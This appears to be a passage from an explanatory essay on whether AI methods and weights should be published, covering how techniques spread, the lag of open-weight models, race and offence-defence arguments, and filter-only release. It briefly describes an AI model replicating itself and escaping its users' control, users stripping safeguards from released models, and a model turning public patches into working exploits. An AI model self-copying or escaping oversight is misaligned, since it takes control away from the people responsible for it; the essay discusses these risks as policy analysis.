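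Computing power is a barrier for individuals. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million. For companies and governments the barrier is lower than it looks. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Kimi K3, released by Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with about 300 employees, came fairly close to the frontier. In July 2026, days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to get there. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3…* quotes SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, who credits a small and extremely talented team and adds that Chinese companies can rent processors abroad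 despite export rules.

How much outsiders gain from publication also depends on the kind of method. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. DeepSeek's GRPO is one of these, and companies could afford to use it because the expensive base model was free to download. When a base model is freely available, publishing a method for this later training gives outsiders much more than publishing a better way to do the initial training, which they could not afford to use.

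Even a finished model can be hard to run. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download it cannot run it on their own machines. This barrier tends to be temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

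Data is harder to copy than an algorithm, so a published method for learning from user feedback is of little help to a developer without users. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, whereas a company that runs a service can learn from its users' conversations and complaints. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could use such feedback directly in reinforcement learning and pull ahead.

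Papers also leave out much practical know-how, such as which attempts failed and how to keep thousands of processors working together. AI is making some of this engineering cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the model GLM-5.3 started from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Building a large training system from a paper is a different and bigger job, but the example shows that a model can quickly turn published technical information into something that works.

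### How methods spread without publication

People take methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on the language model GPT-3. Researchers who move know which experiments failed as well as which worked, so they can pass on more than a paper would. Secrecy may encourage them to leave. Bergal notes that a laboratory that becomes less open may find it harder to recruit. Bergal also doubted in 2020 that the leading organisations could keep software secret from well-resourced people determined to get it.

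A rival can also train on a model's answers, a technique called distillation, though the answers don't reveal how the developer trained the model. Experts disagree about how much distillation explains the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly trained on output from Anthropic's Claude models, but that this falls far short of explaining the results. In The Decoder's article, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind says distillation alone could not explain them. If they are right, Moonshot must also have had other strong methods, whether it invented them or learned them from others.

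Sometimes a method can spread once others know that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with its own reasoning model, R1. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its whole chain of reasoning, so anyone could study or copy the kind of reasoning OpenAI had hidden.

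DeepSeek had published GRPO months before o1 appeared, so we can't say that OpenAI's announcement caused R1. But every laboratory could see from the announcement that a large investment in this approach was likely to pay off. Research managers must choose among many plausible ideas, most of which fail, and they can use a competitor's success to decide where to spend their money. A company that wants to keep a method secret would also have to keep quiet about its results, which is difficult when it is trying to sell the product.

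### DeepSeek-R1 and its reproductions

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a description of its training, but not the training data or code. R1 is therefore a useful test of how much outsiders can do with a description.

The first reproductions took only days. On 24 January Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which applied the recipe for R1-Zero to a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. A base model with 3 billion weights learned to try out combinations, check them and correct itself, for less than $30. A model with half a billion weights just guessed. PPO worked about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the main discovery was how much a simple automatic reward could improve a good enough base model, whatever the exact formula.

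TinyZero reproduced the effect on one puzzle but did not produce a generally capable reasoning model. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology came a little closer the same week. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on about 8,000 problems and doubled its score on the 2024 AIME competition, from 16.7% to 33.3%. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% with a far larger base model. In February, another team with members from Berkeley spent about $4,500 to raise the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 28.8% to 43.1%. They started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so they used DeepSeek's weights as well as its method.

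The most informative attempt came in March from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the same competition after applying its method to a base model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. When the ByteDance team applied GRPO to that base model, they got only 30%. They then made several changes to the training, including the looser limit on each step that DAPO is known for, and reached 50% with half as many training steps. Even a skilled and well-funded team could not match DeepSeek's result from the paper alone. Working out the missing know-how took them about two months. Others then needed much less time, because the team published its code and data.

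Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, started a project called Open R1 in late January to rebuild the missing pieces. By May it had an open dataset and a model with 7 billion weights that roughly matched DeepSeek's model of that size. But the project had trained that model on answers from R1. None of these projects repeated the reinforcement learning on a model as large as R1.

DeepSeek's paper probably added less than the excitement suggested. Within days of R1's release, Moonshot described a similar approach, used for its model Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5% on the same test. If DeepSeek had published nothing, outsiders would still have had a comparable recipe that week. But Moonshot did not release Kimi k1.5's weights, so it offered no substitute for R1's, and several of the cheap projects depended on R1's answers or on the small models made from them.

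### AlphaEvolve and its imitations

In May 2025, Google DeepMind took a more guarded approach to publication by describing its AlphaEvolve system without releasing the code. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score results automatically. Language models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become examples for the next round of suggestions. The method is fully general-purpose because the user's scoring program defines the objective.

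Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard approach based on a 1969 algorithm. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. The accompanying paper explained AlphaEvolve's design in detail.

Within about a week, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open version written from that description. Sharma tested it on one of Google's published examples, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635 and OpenEvolve reached 2.634. The best result before AlphaEvolve was also 2.634, so OpenEvolve had found a very good solution but had not yet shown that it could reproduce AlphaEvolve's improvement. In September the Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve,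 which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result after testing only about 150 programs.

Withholding the code therefore delayed a basic imitation by about a week and a better one by about four months. The delays were short because Google had published the main idea in 2023 with an earlier system, FunSearch, and anyone could pay for access to language models good enough to suggest the changes. The remaining work was ordinary software engineering. Circle packing was also an easy test to copy, since a laptop can score an answer and the target score was known. But imitators could not test their systems on Google's data centres, and matching one geometry result does not show that they would have found the new way to multiply matrices.

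### How far behind are open models?

The best current evidence on how fast abilities spread comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Most analysts take an open model's score and look for the first closed model that did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports Epoch AI's comparison for cybersecurity, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert.

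| Source and date | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
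| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

Some of the differences come from the date on which the analyst measures the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The 64-day figure shows how long the ability took to become public, which is closer to $L$ in the delay model.

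The lag also depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills, but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that require a long series of steps. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. Mantell and Stewart also advise caution, since some scores in Epoch AI's index rest on only a few tests.

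Public tests tend to understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers may be training their models with the public tests in mind, or the questions may have ended up in the training data. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Estimates of the lag can also vary widely for the same model. For DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, yaroslavvb calculates a lag of 9.8 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. SemiAnalysis, using its own set of benchmarks, scored it almost level with GPT-4o, which had come out about seven months earlier.

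It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger average gap than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025.

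These figures are only indirect evidence of how fast methods spread. A laboratory may know exactly how a rival trained its model and still need six months to get the processors, in which case the method spread faster than the model. Or it may match the rival's scores by training on the rival model's answers, without learning the method. The figures also use public release dates. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and closed developers can limit who gets a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The true gap between laboratories would then be larger than the gap between products.

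Releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal how it was made either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore have a model that is three months behind the best without knowing how to make one like it.

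## Whether wide availability protects or endangers

The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so many companies, governments and individuals may soon have roughly the same abilities. Some people expect this to make the world safer because the well-meaning majority will keep everyone else in check. Others expect everyone's safety to depend on the most careless or hostile user.

### The case for spreading AI widely

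OpenAI's founders made the best-known argument for distributing AI widely when they launched the organisation in December 2015. Bostrom quotes one of them, Elon Musk, who thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints an exchange in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Sam Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

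Altman's answer combines a claim about misuse with a claim about power. The claim about power has wide support, even among people who worry about open release, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio warns that companies could use very advanced AI to co-opt their governments, governments could use it to oppress their people, and nations could use it to dominate other nations. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he grants that open-weight models help to share power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also considers it reasonable to fear that one company or organisation will create general AI and choose its values.

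The claim about misuse is weaker, because the number of good users matters less than whether they can stop the bad ones. If defenders with good AI block 99% of 1,000 attacks, about ten will still succeed. Society can tolerate that if each success is a stolen bank account, but not if each is an epidemic.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, make a more cautious case for openness. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, and they expect many outside readers to find flaws that a closed team would miss. They also doubt that secrecy protects anyone for long, because outsiders might take over a closed project by force, its leaders might be corrupted, or a member might defect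 for money or power.

Goertzel and Pitt, who were developing an open-source AGI project themselves, accept that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. But they note that terrorists have so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and online, and they suggest this is because people who join such groups are rarely the ones who can turn cutting-edge research into working technology. This is more reassuring about a published paper, which takes skill to use, than about AI that supplies the skill. They call their preference for openness an intuition and say that nobody can rigorously weigh the considerations.

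### Careful and careless developers

Alexander thinks that Dr. Evil is the wrong worry, because worrying about him assumes that somebody can control the AI. The essay imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and build up a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing, and Dr. Good loses the lead.

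To illustrate this, Alexander invents a group of people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They find a way to build one from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly destroys the whole hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household so that nobody can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

The story rests on the assumption that a mistake by one user destroys everyone, and Alexander makes two further claims to show why this is plausible for AI. The first is that AI might go from well below human ability to far above it very quickly, which he calls a hard takeoff. Evolution took many millions of years to produce our early ancestors, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in only tens of thousands more, so a small further change in a mind can have huge effects. The second is the control problem, the difficulty of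 making a very capable AI do what its designers intended. Alexander accepts that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

Since 2015, AI has advanced very fast but in many steps, and several developers have stayed within months of one another. In that respect, these years fit the slow case better. A sudden jump could still come later, and this pattern is little evidence of whether control will be easy.

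Alexander also argues that people exaggerate the danger of concentrated power. Microsoft once seemed likely to take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments can break up companies that grow too strong. If AI could make a company stronger than the US military before anyone noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and publishing the research would be reckless. These arguments are decent for companies but less convincing for governments, since they rely on the state to restrain whoever has the AI. Alexander's main example of a state with a monopoly is the United States when only it had nuclear weapons, and one country's restraint in the 1940s is not much evidence about other countries or technologies.

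A decade later, *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (Aguirre, 2025) applied similar reasoning to companies that had announced plans to build AGI and release it openly, including Meta and DeepSeek. Aguirre expects users to remove the safeguards from any released AGI, and disputes that everyone would be safer for having it. He argues that giving everyone an expert in everything would help the weaker side most, because criminals and hostile states have far fewer excellent virologists, physicists and security experts than the United States and its allies. Aguirre concedes that AGI could also help with defence, but thinks the countries that are ahead would gain little from it.

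This is a good argument about governments that already have plenty of experts, but it leaves out other defenders. A small hospital can't hire a leading security researcher, so it could gain a lot from an AI that does the same work. Whether that gain outweighs the help the AI gives attackers depends on the type of attack, which Aguirre does not examine.

Aguirre also objects that AGI might not remain anybody's tool. The essay compares it to the cane toad and the zebra mussel, invasive species that people could not get rid of once they had spread. A released AGI could earn money, rent computers and copy itself, and would compete with its former users. If so, wide release would not empower people. This argument applies more to finished, highly autonomous systems than to published methods.

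### Bostrom's race argument

Bostrom worked out in more detail how openness could make careful development harder. The argument is about the last stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it goes as follows:

1. Developers who share algorithms and code differ mainly in their computing power and data.
2. More of them therefore end up close to the front, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
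3. A leader with a small advantage can't pause for safety work without being overtaken.
4. Nor can it accept a safer system that performs worse.
5. So openness makes it more likely that someone builds superintelligence without adequate controls.

Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design and test after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still be three months ahead. If publication has cut the lead to two months, the developer will finish four months behind, possibly behind a rival that skipped the work.

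The fourth step concerns safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slowdown for a while and use the time to find a better safety method or negotiate an agreement with other developers. In a close race, the developer would lose its lead as soon as it switched on the safe version.

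The argument is plausible, but publication is only one cause of a close race. The leading companies now publish much less than they did when Bostrom was writing, which probably gives them some extra time, but rivals have still stayed within months of them.

#### Who gains power from openness

Bostrom agrees with OpenAI's founders that a closer race makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But openness does not necessarily spread power evenly. If hardware is the limiting factor, sharing algorithms favours whoever can afford the most processors. If hardware is plentiful and only a few ideas are missing, openness can help a very small group.

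Bostrom gives a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each researcher has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea within a certain time. A team of ten then has a 65% chance of finding it. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone keeps their findings secret, the team has a 28% chance of finding all three and a person working alone has a 0.1% chance, so the team is 276 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 10%, and the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Openness would then make it more likely that someone working alone finds the final idea and gains control of the future.

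Openness also makes a singleton less likely, which is Bostrom's term for a world order that can solve major global coordination problems, whether it is a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Bostrom worries about a world without one because some future technology might make destruction much cheaper than protection. For instance, a microbe that devastates the environment might become cheap to engineer but remain very expensive to guard against. The more independent groups could make such a microbe, the more likely it is that one would release it, by accident or on purpose, and the harder it would be to reach an agreement to prevent this.

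That reasoning depends heavily on who the few would be. A few governments that answer to their citizens might use their position to make an agreement, but a dictatorship might use it to stay in power permanently. Bostrom acknowledges that the choice also depends on values. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to prefer a close race, because getting some share of an enormously rich future matters much more to them than getting a large share. People who care equally about all future generations should give more weight to avoiding extinction, and Bostrom thinks openness about science and code probably looks worse from that point of view.

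#### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Bostrom points out that developers who share code will tend to build similar systems, so the same flaw may appear in all of them. This is another problem for Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one, because nine slight variations on an unsafe design won't be much use against a tenth. Even quite different AIs might balance one another without protecting people, just as competition among many humans did not protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside us.

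Bostrom describes conditions under which the hope could come true. Developers would have to give their AIs different goals, every AI and alliance of AIs would have to be too weak to seize control, and a state would probably have to enforce the law among them. The AIs might then compete to serve people, much as companies compete for customers. Publishing algorithms would not by itself create any of these conditions.

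#### Open now, closed later

Bostrom's objection to openness applies mainly to the last stage of the race. If that stage is far off, anything a laboratory publishes today will have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A laboratory could publish freely for years, enjoy the benefits, and stop when the danger became serious.

A laboratory that keeps the option to stop sharing can't use its openness to reassure anyone. One attraction of openness is that rivals who expect to share in the benefits of AI have less reason to rush. But they will expect this only if they believe the sharing will continue when the technology becomes most valuable, which is when a reversible policy would end. OpenAI, for example, may have had good reasons to retreat from its founding promise of openness, but a competitor who had relied on that promise would have been disappointed.

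To stop in time, developers must also know when the last stage has begun, and they may recognise it only in hindsight. Bostrom also mentions that going from closed to open may be easier than the reverse. A laboratory that starts open cannot take back what it has published, and its staff may expect to go on publishing.

These arguments concern openness about science and code. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He is less sure about openness about capabilities. It helps governments and the public prepare, but in one model of the AI race it makes developers take more risks.

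### Offence and defence

Besides affecting competition between developers, published research can directly help attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to estimate which side gains more. They take the offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and apply it to a piece of knowledge.

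Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not have got it otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe describe these attackers as being in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A first-rate state laboratory might discover the method by itself, and an amateur might not understand the paper, but a competent group between them could use a method it could not have invented. The zone depends on what is published. New ideas help skilled groups that could not quite have come up with them, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help groups that can't afford to train a model.

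Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept that researchers can justify publishing by saying somebody else will soon publish the same thing, even where this means a single paper adds little risk. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders benefit from publication if they didn't already have the knowledge, if it prompts more people to look for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if they can get that solution to everyone who needs it. Whether the last two conditions hold varies enormously between fields, as Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show.

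| What someone publishes | Is there a good defence? | How hard is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a computer program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Easy, since many programs update themselves |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up the master-key system | Hard, since owners must change locks by hand |
| A method for enriching uranium | Very little, and the method doesn't help anyone build a better shelter | Hard, for the few protections that exist |
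| A method for imitating voices | Detecting fakes, or no longer trusting voices | Hard, since it means monitoring calls or changing habits |

#### Why software bugs may be a bad guide

When OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied, as security researchers often do, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 and published it to show that holding the model back was futile.

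These arguments work well for software bugs because a patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often used to exploit weaknesses other than software bugs. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and deeply ingrained. No software update can change it, and telling people to trust nothing they hear would also do damage.

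Software that detects AI output can help, but it has limits. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others build defences against such models. When the team discarded the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Even a good detector may be too expensive or intrusive to use, since catching a fake voice could mean listening to everyone's calls.

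Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. That seems right for the voice and text systems they discuss. But they leave out accidents and the wider benefits of research, so a paper that slightly helps criminals might still be well worth publishing. AI has also since become good at finding software flaws, and the lessons of computer security should apply best to that use.

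Even there, the old lessons apply only partly. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview benefited from having it before attackers did, which supports delaying publication more than publishing immediately. Publishing a fix has always started a race between users installing it and attackers studying it, and AI has made attackers faster, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

### When one laboratory can decide for everyone

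*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why harmful releases would happen too often even if every laboratory were careful and cared only about the common good. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and that person has often made the biggest mistake.

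Say ten laboratories have discovered the same harmful method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. Each one is right 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one releases it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So a group of quite reliable laboratories releases the method 40% of the time. With twenty laboratories it would be 64%.

The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the release is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each laboratory's estimate of a release's value is off by a random amount. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has about a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four does is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of the four does is about 0.5%. The curse is therefore worst for releases that are moderately harmful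 or hard to judge, and it rarely leads to obviously terrible ones.

#### How far the errors are independent

The 40% figure assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run similar safety tests. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful release would be 5%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 40%.

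Shared errors make the curse milder but harder to correct by voting. Suppose the ten laboratories agreed to release a method only if at least six of them approved. If their errors were independent, the chance of a harmful release would be about three in a million. If they all shared a single error, it would still be 5%, because a vote doesn't help when the same evidence has misled everyone. To benefit from a vote, the laboratories therefore need to test the method in different ways.

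#### Useful work that nobody releases

The same calculation applies when any member can block an action. Suppose ten laboratories must all consent to a release that would do good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Giving every laboratory a veto would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias against it. A majority vote avoids both, provided that the errors are fairly independent.

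Laboratories can also correct for the curse without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each should be if good and bad releases are equally common and a typical error is as large as a typical release's value. A laboratory that is alone should release whenever it estimates the release's value to be above 0. If two laboratories could each release the method, both should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. A laboratory that is keener to release than its peers should therefore ask what they might have noticed that it hasn't.

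One objection to deferring to the group is that progress often comes from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that a vote could include everyone affected instead of just those able to act. They also accept that deferring to the group makes things worse where people are already too reluctant to act.

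Whether AI companies are too reluctant to release their work depends on the kind of work. Most have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret, which probably keeps useful ideas hidden. But a company that is behind can win users by giving away its weights. In the model, everyone acts for the common good, so a commercial motive to release makes it even more likely than in the model that somebody will.

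In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They held to it until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. The pause shows that scientists can agree to voluntary restraint, but stopping for several months would be hard for companies whose progress is only months apart.

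### The smallpox genome

To explain the danger of open AGI, Bengio asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. The obvious answer seems to be no, but the smallpox genome has been public for many years. Anyone who uses the comparison must either argue that publishing the genome was a mistake or explain why AI is more dangerous.

Such genomes stayed public by deliberate choice. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, US agencies asked whether databases should restrict the genomes of likely bioterror agents. By then the National Research Council, an American advisory body, counted complete genomes for more than 100 disease-causing microbes, including smallpox. The council's *Seeking Security* (2004) recommended no new restrictions, for three main reasons.

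- Open data helps defenders. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, scientists needed to share results quickly in order to understand a new disease.
- Restrictions would not work. A genome is a small file, copies already existed around the world, and databases in other countries would still offer it.
- A sequence is not a weapon. Using one to cause harm takes advanced skills, and a determined attacker could use a natural strain without it.

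The council's report accepts some secrecy, so the council goes too far in calling the choice between security and openness a "false dichotomy". The government had classified certain sequences used in its germ sensors so that nobody could alter a germ to escape detection. The council also recommended regular reviews in case new technology changed the risks.

In 2018 a team described in a paper how it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that does not make people ill, from pieces of mail-order DNA. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* accepted it. Lewis (2018) asks in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which work goes ahead if even one scientist in a hundred is willing to do it. It may have been, but the two journals may have rejected the paper for reasons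 other than safety.

Experts disagreed about how much the horsepox paper added. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) agrees that specialists already knew the synthesis was possible, but warns that most people would never have made the connection without news reports explaining it. Information that is already public can therefore become more dangerous when someone points out how it could be used.

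The smallpox case supports both sides to some extent. No one is known to have used the public genome to recreate the virus, and researchers have been able to use it freely throughout. But a main reason for thinking it safe to publish was the difficulty of turning a sequence into a virus, and this has become less difficult since 2004. The council could recommend new reviews, but they could not make the genome secret again.

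A paper on a training method resembles the genome more than a finished model does. Both the paper and the genome are useless without equipment and skill, and society can restrict access to the equipment, since companies that make DNA or rent out processors can refuse suspicious orders. Model weights are much closer to the finished product, because running them takes only suitable hardware. The comparison therefore offers some support for publishing methods and much less for releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Even for methods, that support weakens as capable base models become free to download and AI does more of the engineering, just as cheaper DNA weakened the case for publishing the genome.

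## The proposal to release only an ethical filter

A developer that considers a method too dangerous to publish could still publish the parts of its work that make AI safer. Under the filter-only proposal, the developer keeps its general problem-solver private and releases only the ethical filter, the component that judges what an AI system should not do. Other people can attach the filter to their own systems without learning how the private problem-solver works.

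If a developer instead releases a problem-solver with a filter attached, recipients get both parts, and safety depends on their being unable to separate them. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, discusses preventing separation with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that people can run it but not take it apart. Whether anyone can make the technique efficient enough for neural networks is an open question. The filter-only proposal does not need it, because the developer keeps the dangerous part, the problem-solver.

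Hardly anyone has defended the proposal in print in exactly this form. Bostrom comes closest, with his view that openness about safety techniques is good if it doesn't reveal too much else. Some robot engineers have argued for building the ethical part of a machine separately, but for engineering reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic share filters or the methods behind them while keeping their best models private, but they treat filters as one layer of protection among several. The strongest version of the proposal, which combines these positions, is that a published filter would make many systems safer, that it would reveal little about how to build a powerful problem-solver, and that enough developers would use it to make a difference.

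### Speeding up protection

The main rationale is differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The outcome depends on which arrives first, so research that speeds up both can still leave the world less safe.

Bostrom argues that safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so a policy of publishing everything would speed up other AI research more than safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate safeguards are 8 years away and dangerous systems are 10 years away. If publishing everything brings safeguards forward by one year and dangerous systems forward by three, both arrive in year 7 and the two-year margin disappears. If developers publish only the safety work, safeguards arrive in year 7 and dangerous systems still arrive in year 10.

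Outside scrutiny may also help a filter more than it helps a problem-solver. Bostrom points out that developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do, but can more easily fool themselves about whether the systems are safe.

The example assumes that the safety work contains nothing useful for building dangerous systems. How well this holds for a filter depends on what the filter does.

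### Three places to put a filter

A filter can judge what the user asks for, what would happen if the system acted, or what the system produces. The farm planner from earlier shows how these differ. Its second action has the highest crop yield but causes 6 units of pollution, while its first yields less but causes only 1.

#### Screening goals and requests

A request filter checks the user's goal against a written policy before the problem-solver starts, and either passes it on or refuses it. On the farm, it would refuse a request to maximise pollution but allow a request to maximise yield. The planner would then pick the second action, which causes 6 units of pollution. The filter could not detect this in advance because it does not receive the predictions.

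A filter of this kind needs to understand the request but not how to fulfil it, so publishing one reveals relatively little.

#### Checking predicted outcomes

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe a separate "Ethical Layer" that checks a robot's behaviour before the robot acts. It can check a goal such as delivering a package to a room, a task such as opening the door, or a single movement. It works in a loop:

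1. Generate: the robot's ordinary controller, or a special module, proposes several possible actions.
2. Predict: a simulator containing models of the robot, the people nearby and their surroundings works out what each action would lead to.
3. Evaluate: another module scores the predicted outcomes against a set of ethical rules, and can forbid an action or force the robot to take one.
4. Repeat: if no action is acceptable, the generating module uses the result to look for a better one.

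For example, if the simulator predicts that opening the door would hit somebody, the robot can look for alternatives and warn the person first. On the farm, a limit of 5 units of pollution would rule out the second action, and the planner would choose the first.

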